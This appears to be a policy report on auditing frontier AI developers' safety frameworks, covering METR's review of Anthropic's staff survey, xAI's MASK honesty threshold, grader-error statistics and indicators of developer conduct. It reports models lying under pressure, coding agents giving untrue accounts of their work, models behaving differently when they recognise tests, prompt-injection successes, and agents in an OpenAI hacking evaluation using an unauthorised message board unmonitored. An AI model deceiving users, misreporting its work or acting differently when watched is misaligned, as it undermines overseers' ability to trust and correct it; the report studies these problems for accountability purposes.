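They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

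### When the criterion rests on expert opinion

Some thresholds are hard to test directly, so developers ask people for their judgement. Anthropic did this to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. In the system card, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had "saturated" most of the automated tests, meaning it scored too well for them to rule out the capability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

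METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the survey. The key question was whether the model could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people at first chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not.

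Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR considered the claim inaccurate. A correct summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

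Even 16 clear answers would have given little reassurance, because someone who put the chance at 49% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR also criticised the survey's wording. The company told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" the higher risk level, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have encouraged low estimates. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

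The follow-up was also a problem because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the threshold, perhaps by imagining a harder one, but nobody asked them. It would have been fairer to question everyone, or a random selection from both groups, and to publish the first answers alongside the final ones.

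An auditor can check how the company collected and used experts' forecasts, even though it can't prove the forecasts right. Before the survey, the company should record whom it will ask, how long they have used the model, the exact question, and the result that would rule out the threshold. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. The auditor could also run the survey, so that employees don't have to give their employer an unwelcome answer. Reporting the full spread of answers would also help. The system card's estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, so a few very high estimates probably pulled up the mean.

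The auditor should also judge the quality of the survey separately from whether its conclusion is true. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report established this. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

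METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing every researcher. Anthropic's July 2026 policy addresses this possibility. A model reaches the policy's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. AI progress at double its previous rate also meets the threshold if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic explains that doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, a year at the doubled rate would bring roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

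With an agreed measure of progress, an auditor could check that calculation without a staff survey, but would still have to judge how much of the acceleration was due to automation. The condition about replacing staff is also harder to meet than the survey's, which concerned a single entry-level researcher. A revision can therefore make a threshold both easier to audit and less strict.

### Reviews that outsiders have completed

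As of December 2026, no completed third-party review of whether a frontier developer followed its own safety framework appears to be public. Anthropic and G42 both promised to commission one, but neither seems to have published a result. A year earlier, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks. A company could have commissioned a confidential review, but that would give the public no assurance.

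METR's work on the Opus 4.6 survey is the closest published example, but it assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion about one category of risk, not whether the company had kept the promises in its policy. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April 2026. METR received unpublished documents and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The review resembled an AAL-1 audit in its duration and its reliance on material the company supplied. Anthropic could veto publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way and in the end removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

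Anthropic has since given outsiders a more formal role. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic has also given the Trust the power to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists other outside checks, including tests by government institutes and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate is evidence of how the company manages AI in general, but does not establish that Anthropic kept a particular promise in its safety policy. According to the same page, Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, a California law. A review of the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not settle whether the company had obeyed that law.

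Anthropic has also reviewed its own compliance and acknowledged a small number of lapses, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that archives company policies. In one case, it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. An internal review is less independent than an outside one, but this finding is exact because the commitment had a deadline, and an outside reviewer with the dated test records could have confirmed it quickly.

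## How to measure whether a model behaves as required

Dated records can show whether a company sent a report to outside experts on time, but not whether its model is honest. Honesty depends on what the model does across a range of situations, and a reviewer can observe only a sample of them. The reviewer therefore relies on an indicator, such as the share of test questions on which the model lies, and has to work out how strong that evidence is.

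### From an adjective to a number

A requirement that a model be "honest" doesn't specify which behavior to count, so the tester has to define that first. A test of honesty might count only statements that contradict what the model otherwise treats as true, because a false statement alone may be a mistake.

The tester then chooses the range of situations to test. A model may answer plain questions truthfully and still lie often when its instructions give it a reason to. The range also covers the language of the conversation, the tools the model can use, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation).

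Nobody can test every case, so the tester needs a sampling method that specifies how to pick cases, how many to run and whether to run each one more than once. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each response counts as a violation. The rule also needs a threshold and a permitted uncertainty. If the limit is 5% and a model fails 4% of a small test, its true failure rate could easily be 6%. The rule should specify whether the estimate itself or the top of its margin of error has to be below the limit.

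Mistakes about the range are easy to make and hard for outsiders to notice. xAI tests whether its Grok models refuse harmful requests in six languages. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported the share of these requests that the model answered as 0.00. Two months later, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that earlier cards had covered only the English prompts, a much narrower range than a reader would have assumed. On the full test, the share was 0.07 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.05 without it. xAI warned that the old and new results were not directly comparable, so they don't show that the newer model was worse.

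A rule can also leave open whether it covers attacks. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) requires models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, but 20% when the request came with a prompt injection, which is text meant to override the system's instructions. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so the 20% is not a breach. But the framework doesn't specify whether requests with prompt injections count towards the limit, so a reviewer would have to decide.

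### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model violates a rule with probability p each time, and a tester runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no violations at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a violation, the upper bound is about 0.3%, or about 3,000 violations in a million similar uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. A single violation in the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4,700 per million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a violation.

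Whether 3,000 possible violations are tolerable depends on what they are. A company might accept that many rude replies but not that many usable recipes for a pathogen. Random testing soon becomes impractical for very dangerous and rare failures, so testers search for them instead. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex came from such a search. A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter it, and the evidence from an unsuccessful search is hard to quantify.

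The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and often they aren't. A tester who writes 50 scenarios and words each one 20 different ways has 1,000 prompts. But if the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the tester has effectively run only 50 tests, and the upper bound is about 6%, not 0.3%.

Rounding can hide violations too. A rate printed as 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%, which is 5,000 violations per million tests. A developer can avoid this by publishing the number of violations and the number of tests, from which anyone can calculate the bound.

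### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far the arithmetic has treated the grader as infallible. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real violations it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses it correctly passes. The violations it reports are a mixture of real ones and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

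true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 (it catches 80% of real violations) and a specificity of 0.98 (it passes 98% of acceptable responses), and it reports violations in 3% of responses. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. In 1,000 responses, the grader would catch about 10 of the roughly 13 real violations and raise about 20 false alarms. About two thirds of the violations it reports would therefore be mistakes, despite its high specificity.

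When violations are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. In the same example, the true rate would be zero with a specificity of 0.97 and about 2.5% with 0.99. One percentage point of specificity matters more here than most differences between models. To estimate specificity to within one point, a tester would need experts to check about 750 acceptable responses. These should come from the range the test covers, since a grader that works well in English may do worse in Arabic.

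Grader errors also affect results in which no violations were flagged. If a grader catches only 80% of violations and flags none in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from about 3,000 per million to about 3,750.

### The rule that xAI set for honesty

The safety framework that xAI published on 20 August 2025 contains one of the few numerical thresholds for model behaviour in any developer's framework. It makes deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a public test of whether models lie under pressure. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* reports results for 30 widely used models and states with confidence that honesty did not improve as models grew. A developer therefore can't rely on a larger model to solve the problem.

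As xAI describes the procedure, a tester first puts the model in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie and records its answer. The tester then asks about the same matter separately, without that incentive, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to protect a manufacturer's reputation, and a customer asks whether a heater has ever caught fire. If the model denies it but consistently acknowledges the fires when asked neutrally, the denial counts as a lie. The denial doesn't count as a lie if the model never knew about the fires.

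The dishonesty rate is the fraction of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Every other response counts as honest, even when the model has no consistent belief. If a model lies on 490 of 1,000 questions and has consistent beliefs on 800, its dishonesty rate is 49%, but it lied on 61% of the questions where a lie was possible.

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model. The company wrote that it intended the model for coding and did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training was partly responsible for the high rate, because that training had taught the model to answer every request that did not show a clear intent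 to do something prohibited.

This explanation doesn't fit the rule. The framework makes no exception for coding models, and xAI said in the same card that it ran the standard tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts by itself than when it only chats. xAI has a fairer point about relevance. It ran MASK through a plain interface, not in the software that lets the model edit and run code, so the score may be weak evidence of the model's honesty when coding. But then xAI had no published evidence about honesty in the model's intended use, which is hardly a reason to waive the limit.

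Measurement error can't explain the result either. For the true rate to be 50%, a grader that caught every lie would have had to mislabel about 44% of honest answers as lies. This is one of the easiest disputes about safety frameworks to judge so far. The release broke xAI's own rule, although the rule was voluntary at the time because SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

### Whether 49% is below 50%

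The next models scored much closer to the limit. The margins in this table assume 1,000 independent questions, the size xAI gives for the dataset.

| Model and mode | Card | Dishonesty rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 69.1% to 74.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | 43.9% to 50.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | 60.0% to 66.0% |
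| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | 45.9% to 52.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | 42.9% to 49.1% |

xAI's card lists 49% as the dishonesty rate for Grok 4.1 Thinking, but Gallagher's secondary account mistakenly calls it an "honesty rate". That reading would put the dishonesty rate at 51%, which would be a breach.

The standard error is the square root of 0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so Grok 4.1 Thinking's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 52%. A model that lied half the time would measure at 49% or lower in about 27% of such tests. A tester would need about 9,600 questions to reduce the margin to one point.

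Whether this matters depends on how one reads the rule. If "on MASK" means the score on this particular set of questions, the model passed, because 49% is less than 50%. The only uncertainty would be that its answers vary between runs. If the rule is meant to limit how often the model lies under pressure in general, the questions are a sample, and the result doesn't establish that the model was under the limit. The literal reading is better for a compliance review because the company promised a score, but the broader reading matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the model is honest.

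Grader error could affect the result more than sampling error, and the company gives no error rates for the grader. If it had the sensitivity and specificity from the earlier example, an observed 49% would correspond to a true rate of about 60%. The grader in that example is invented, and a real one might be more accurate or err in the other direction, but an error of this size would far exceed the one-point margin.

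The rule also doesn't specify which configuration has to pass. xAI offered Grok 4 Fast both with and without reasoning, and the mode without reasoning scored 63%. Adding a system prompt instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. So whether the model meets the limit depends on the mode and the prompt. If the rule applies to every mode that customers can use, the release of Grok 4 Fast was a second breach.

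The same card is inconsistent about that line in the prompt. xAI wrote in one passage that it had implemented an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction to avoid deception. Its framework from the previous month had stated that the company directly instructs its models not to deceive users. An auditor could settle this in minutes by reading the deployed prompt. *The MASK Benchmark* had also reported that telling models to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, though many lies remained.

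A more complete rule would not be difficult to write. It might require the upper end of the 95% margin to be below 50% in every mode the company sells. It might also require testing with the deployed system prompt on a fixed version of MASK, and published error rates for the grader. Of the four scores from September and November, only Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking's would clearly have met the requirement on the margin.

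### How later cards changed the test

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and dated 30 December, kept the limit of 1 in 2 in the same words. The measurement then changed twice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The company called the new model significantly more honest, possibly because it followed instructions better.

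The card doesn't describe the modification. Its figure for Grok 4 is 43%, the same as in the Grok 4.1 card, which predates the modification. The modification may have made no difference to Grok 4's score, or the company may have compared the new model's score on the modified test with Grok 4's score on the original. The table also leaves out Grok 4.1, which is more recent than Grok 4 and had scored 49%. It has no honesty score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK's system prompts interfered with the instructions to each copy. Customers could therefore use a mode whose honesty the company had not measured on this test.

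In July, the reported rate fell to 0.67% in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). The card used "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role and not asserting a belief. A good argument for the change is that the company defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker intends others to take as true, which excludes an actor's lines. But prompts that pressure a model to lie often do so by giving it a role, such as the manufacturer's spokesman in the heater example. A generous grader could excuse the spokesman's denial as a performance, even though it would mislead a real customer.

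Because the model and the grading changed at the same time, nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributed to the fall from 27% to 0.67%. Grading the same Grok 4.5 responses under the old and new rules would separate the two effects. It would also help to publish the number of responses the grader excused as role-play, with a sample of them for outsiders to check.

The score's role also changed. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, and two weeks later xAI described the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". By that description, a bad score alone would no longer block a release, so a reviewer would have less to check than under the 2025 rule, however low the number is.

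xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, at least compares two models on a test with the same name and the same description. The rate rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Whether this is a real deterioration depends on the number of questions, which neither card states. It can't be a single run of 1,000, because 0.67% of 1,000 is not a whole number. With about 1,000 questions for each model, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the rise, but with 300 it would be quite a plausible one. A changelog notes that the company corrected the MASK result five days after publication, without giving the earlier value.

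### Testing models against written specifications

A requirement can be as simple as a single adjective, but some developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Researchers have begun to test models against these documents clause by clause. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split such documents into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had models grade the answers. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers. They also used developers' own models as graders, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules as judged by that developer's other models.

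In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the documents themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as a user's right to make their own decisions and the duty to protect them from harm. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each response favoured or opposed each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

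These disagreements helped predict violations when the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Cases in which all five broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where models disagreed strongly as elsewhere. A regulator could use this method to find doubtful clauses with little effort, because it wouldn't have to decide the right answer first. Disagreement doesn't prove a violation, though, since two models may each follow a reasonable reading of the same clause. Models that agree may also all be making the same mistake.

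Three models graded whether responses complied, and they often disagreed. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.42. The researchers traced many of the disagreements to different interpretations of the specification's wording. This limits the correction for grader error, because sensitivity and specificity are defined only if each response has a correct verdict. When the wording allows two verdicts, someone has to settle its meaning before anyone can measure the grader's accuracy.

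The researchers in such a study also built the scenarios to be difficult, so the violation rates can be used to compare models but not to predict how often violations will occur in everyday use.

Developers have adopted related methods. For Grok 4.20, xAI used an automated auditor that expands handwritten situations into detailed scenarios meant to put the model under pressure. xAI reports how often the model showed each unwanted tendency, such as acting against the interests of the company operating it. The handwritten situations largely determine what such an audit can find, so a reviewer would want to see them, or at least know who wrote them and whether they cover the clauses in dispute.

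### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Without that, a large sample and an accurate grader don't help. MASK does well in one important respect, because it separates lying from being wrong. A test that only counted false answers would rate an ignorant model as dishonest and a well-informed liar as more honest than it is.

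MASK may not separate honesty from obedience. If a system prompt pushes a model to mislead someone, a model that follows instructions closely may lie more. If the prompt also tells it to be truthful, the same model may lie less. xAI's explanations fit both cases. It linked Grok Code Fast 1's high dishonesty rate to training that made the model answer most requests, and suggested that Grok 4.20's lower rate came from better instruction-following. A model's score could therefore change because it handles instructions differently, even if it is no more or less inclined to deceive people of its own accord.

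That matters because the framework uses MASK as its threshold for loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong critique of the 2025 framework, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". xAI holds that a tendency to deceive may raise the overall risk. A model that readily lies to users is harder to supervise, so a high score is a reasonable warning sign. But the worst case is a model that deceives its own developer to pursue its own aim, and a model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still do that. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the developer would keep control.

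Evaluators can examine construct validity by running two tests of the same property and checking whether they agree. The Grok 4.20 card reports two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one, a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Grok 4.20 changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. For the other, xAI took real conversations, for example about UFO sightings, and created two versions of each in which the user holds opposite beliefs. The model's responses differed substantially in 35% of pairs, almost the same as Grok 4's 36%. A developer that published only the first test could claim a clear improvement, even though the second, which is closer to how people talk to the model, showed almost none.

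The same is true of tests for coding models. Besides MASK-Rectified, xAI gave Grok 4.5 an internal test that compares an agent's account of its work with the files it left behind. Only 84% of its reports were fully true, though the two rival models tested scored lower, at 59% and 38%. An untrue report isn't necessarily a lie, since the agent may wrongly believe that it ran a command. But a programmer who relies on the agent would care more about the 16% of reports that weren't fully true than about the 0.67% on MASK-Rectified. A test like this would have been far more relevant to Grok Code Fast 1 than the one xAI discounted.

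### Comparing a model before and after

To show that a requirement changed a model's behaviour, a tester needs measurements from before and after, taken under conditions that are as similar as possible. Both measurements need the same questions, grader, system prompt and number of attempts, and if any of these has changed, the tester needs to run the old model again. The old model therefore has to remain available, which a regulator could require.

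Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison more precise. Grok 4 lied on 43% of MASK questions and Grok 4.1 Thinking on 49%, 6 points more. Treating the two scores as separate samples of 1,000 questions gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points on the difference, so the newer model probably did lie more on this test. Someone with the individual answers could reduce that margin by counting only the questions on which the two models differed. Suppose Grok 4.1 newly lied on 100 questions and stopped lying on 40. The difference would still be 6 points, but the margin would shrink to about 2.3.

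One indicator can improve while others get worse. Between the Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 model cards, the reported dishonesty rate fell, but compliance with harmful requests on AgentHarm, a test in which the model can act through software tools, rose from 14% for Grok 4.1 Thinking to 30%. The success rate of prompt injections on another test rose from 5% to 33%. xAI did not print the earlier figures beside these results, and the test settings may have differed. In xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in chat less often than Grok 4 (14% against 19%), but more often when the system prompt encouraged misuse (32% against 16%). Anyone who claims that a model has become safer therefore has to say in which situations, and should choose the indicators before seeing the results.

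Published tests, such as the 1,000 public scenarios in MASK, lose value over time because developers can train on them, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. A tester can check for this by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty and keeping them secret. If a model's dishonesty rate fell from 49% to 10% on the public questions but only to 40% on the new ones, most of the apparent improvement would be specific to the test. The tester can confirm that the two sets are equally hard by giving both to an older model that has seen neither.

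Models may act differently when they recognise a test, even one made up of unseen questions. xAI acknowledges this in its framework. In the Grok 4.20 audit, the model mentioned in 9% of cases that it might be under test, and xAI noted that it could have been aware of this in other cases without saying so.

Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 1,000 tests without a violation, only 100 are then evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on violations rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognises every test, the results provide no bound for ordinary use. The usual formula holds only for situations that the model can't tell apart from those in the sample. A reviewer can't simply correct for this as with grader error, because nobody knows what share of tests the model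 recognises. More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't show how much of it remains.

Evidence from real use is the best available complement. A developer can randomly sample conversations from before and after a change, remove personal details, and ask graders to look for violations without telling them which period each conversation comes from. The samples have to be large because violations are usually rare in ordinary use. The developer needs about 4,700 conversations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. The mix of users may also change between the periods, so the developer should compare similar kinds of request. Graders can't detect some lies from a transcript because they don't know what the model believes or what really happened.

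xAI refers to evidence of this kind in its 2025 framework, where it wrote that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and that they did not show "high levels of concerning propensities". It did not state how many conversations it examined, how it chose them, who graded them or what level would count as high. The claim is hard to check without these details, which would let an auditor repeat the assessment on a fresh sample.

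## Which signs show that a developer has changed its conduct

Reviewers need indicators of a developer's conduct to establish whether a safety standard changed the company, because tests of its model can't establish that. Good indicators are scarce because the evidence that outsiders can easily collect is mostly about what a company publishes.

### Documents, activities, decisions and outcomes

Evidence about conduct comes in four kinds. Documents include frameworks, policies and system cards. Activities include testing, monitoring and committee meetings. Decisions are choices the developer could have made differently, such as delaying a launch or halting a training run. Outcomes are the results, such as whether safeguards stop attackers or a model stays inside its test environment.

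A developer can add documents and activities without changing any decision or outcome. Suppose it increases its pre-release tests from 20 to 40 and doubles the length of its system card, but still launches every model on the date its sales team chose months earlier. A reviewer who counted tests and pages would report great progress, although no test result could have affected a launch. Tests and reports are also much cheaper than delays and more often required by law. SB 53, for example, lets the developer decide when it would hold a model back.

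The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that all of them except xAI had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had warned of "safety washing", in which companies overstate the quality of their frameworks. It proposed grading a framework's adequacy separately from the company's adherence to it.

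OpenAI's handling of the events before the Hugging Face breach shows how an investigation can fail to affect a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says that the company's responders investigated suspicious agent activity and, on 27 June, linked it to a hacking evaluation. They advised in writing that stopping the evaluation "was not required", and it continued.

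Decisions can mislead too. A developer that tests carelessly finds few problems and has little reason to delay anything, so a reviewer has to compare the number of delays with the number of serious findings. Outcomes matter most to the public, but they depend partly on luck, and the worst ones are too rare to count. For most purposes, a reviewer will learn more from what a developer did after bad news than from any other evidence.

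### Four tests of a good indicator

A useful indicator should be hard for a company that hasn't changed to produce. It should predate the decision it is supposed to affect, because a risk assessment written after a launch can't have influenced the launch. An outsider should be able to check it without relying on the company's word. It should also be something that would have been different without the standard, because otherwise it is evidence only of what the company wanted to do anyway.

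None of the obvious candidates passes all four tests.

| Candidate | Costly to fake? | Dated before the decision? | Can an outsider check it? | Different without the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of external testing before launch | Partly, since the company can ignore the results | Yes | Yes, by asking the testers | Unclear without a comparison |
| Launches delayed or restricted after a finding | Yes | Only if someone recorded the planned date | Rarely, since launch plans are private | Often unclear |
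| Safeguards running on the release date | Yes | Only if someone recorded the settings earlier | Yes for public products, no for internal use | Partly, since companies also fear lawsuits |
| Time from incident to disclosure | Partly, since the company can choose the starting point | Only with a dated log of the first warning | Only if the incident becomes known | Clearer if a law sets a deadline |
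| Share of launches with a complete report | No | Only if published by launch day | Yes | Clearer for content that only the law requires |

The number of days of external testing depends on which versions of the model are counted. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's launch on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its access began on 26 October, 22 days before launch. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio therefore had seven days with versions close to the released one, and OpenAI had four days to act on the final report. A regulator that rewarded companies only for the length of access could end up rewarding them for giving testers an outdated model.

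The same test produced a better indicator. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test on evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request, and SecureBio confirmed the change. This doesn't establish that a standard caused the change, since OpenAI might have fixed the problem anyway, but it is good evidence that the testing could affect what the company released.

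The case also shows how to check safeguards on the release date. Every version with the full production safeguards refused the task from the start, so someone who tested only the finished product would have missed the weak layer underneath. Outsiders can't run such a check on models in internal use. OpenAI had written about the importance of monitoring those models. Not For Private Gain notes that, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A reviewer therefore needs logs from the period in question.

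Time to disclosure depends heavily on which event it is measured from. OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, 24 days after the responders' advice of 27 June, and 70 days after the agents began using an unauthorised message board on 12 May. A company could report any of these delays by choosing a different starting event. The public wouldn't have learned much from California's 15-day deadline either because, as KQED points out, those reports go to a state office. The indicator also omits every incident that a company keeps to itself.

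Complete reports are the easiest of the five signs to check, but the weakest evidence that a developer has changed its decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, covers internal deployment, safeguards and each area of dangerous capability, and has a change log that shows later edits. A reviewer could give it full marks for punctuality and coverage, but a developer can report a bad result fully and still release the model.

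### Comparing companies with and without the standard

The hardest test to apply is whether an indicator would have been different without the standard. Researchers in economics and public policy often use difference-in-differences for this, which compares the change at organisations that a rule covers with the change at organisations that it doesn't.

In a hypothetical case, a law begins to require external testing at some AI companies. At the covered companies, the median testing time before launch rises from 10 days to 16. At the others, it rises from 9 days to 13 over the same period, perhaps because customers have started to ask for testing.

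effect = (16 − 10) − (13 − 9) = 6 − 4 = 2 days

If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the law accounts for at most 2 of the 6 extra days. Someone who looked only at the covered companies would have attributed all 6 to it.

That condition is an assumption, and the figures for the two years can't confirm it, but a researcher can check whether testing changed by the same amount in both groups in earlier years. If testing at the covered companies was already growing by two days a year more than at the others, the law may have had no effect. The estimate can also be too low if companies outside the law copy the new practice because they expect it to cover them soon, since the calculation would then subtract part of the law's effect.

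When only a few companies are covered, one company can account for the entire change in the median. Suppose five companies test for 6, 8, 10, 16 and 18 days, so the median is 10. If the company that tests for 10 days moves to 17 and the others don't change, the median rises to 16. Researchers should therefore publish each company's figure as well as the median.

It is hard to find a comparison group for large frontier AI developers. SB 53 gives its heavier duties only to them, so the companies without those duties are mostly smaller or less advanced and may test less because they have less money. Large incidents also make it harder to attribute a change to the law. If covered companies had lengthened their testing in the autumn of 2026, the Hugging Face breach would have been as plausible a cause as SB 53.

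Some developers signed the EU Code of Practice and others didn't, so comparing the two groups might show whether the Code changed their conduct. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that signatories disclosed slightly more than non-signatories. But this comparison covers only one date, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Estimating the Code's effect would also require comparable scores from before the signing, but Wan and colleagues rewrote their indicators that year.

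### What the company scorecards measure

Several groups score AI companies on safety or openness. Their scores give reviewers a ready-made record of many companies, but most of these groups can learn about a company's conduct only from what the company says about it.

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and watermark generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on information the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

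Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6%. They didn't report a kappa, but if each awarded about 53% of the points, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.51. They named the vague wording of the commitments as a main source of disagreement. For example, Meta received the point for the commitment to "protect children" because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

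Only 7 of the 30 indicators concern public reporting. The other 23 concern conduct, but a company earned those points only if it had published evidence. A zero could therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The average score for the commitment to protect weights is 17% in one part of the study and 22.9% in another, because Palantir is listed with no points in the text but full marks in the tables.

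Companies could also earn points without changing anything. Watermarking had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because half of the companies had no audio or image models to watermark and received full marks. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies advertise the abilities of the models they sell. Such points don't show that a company would have acted differently without the commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed anything because of it.

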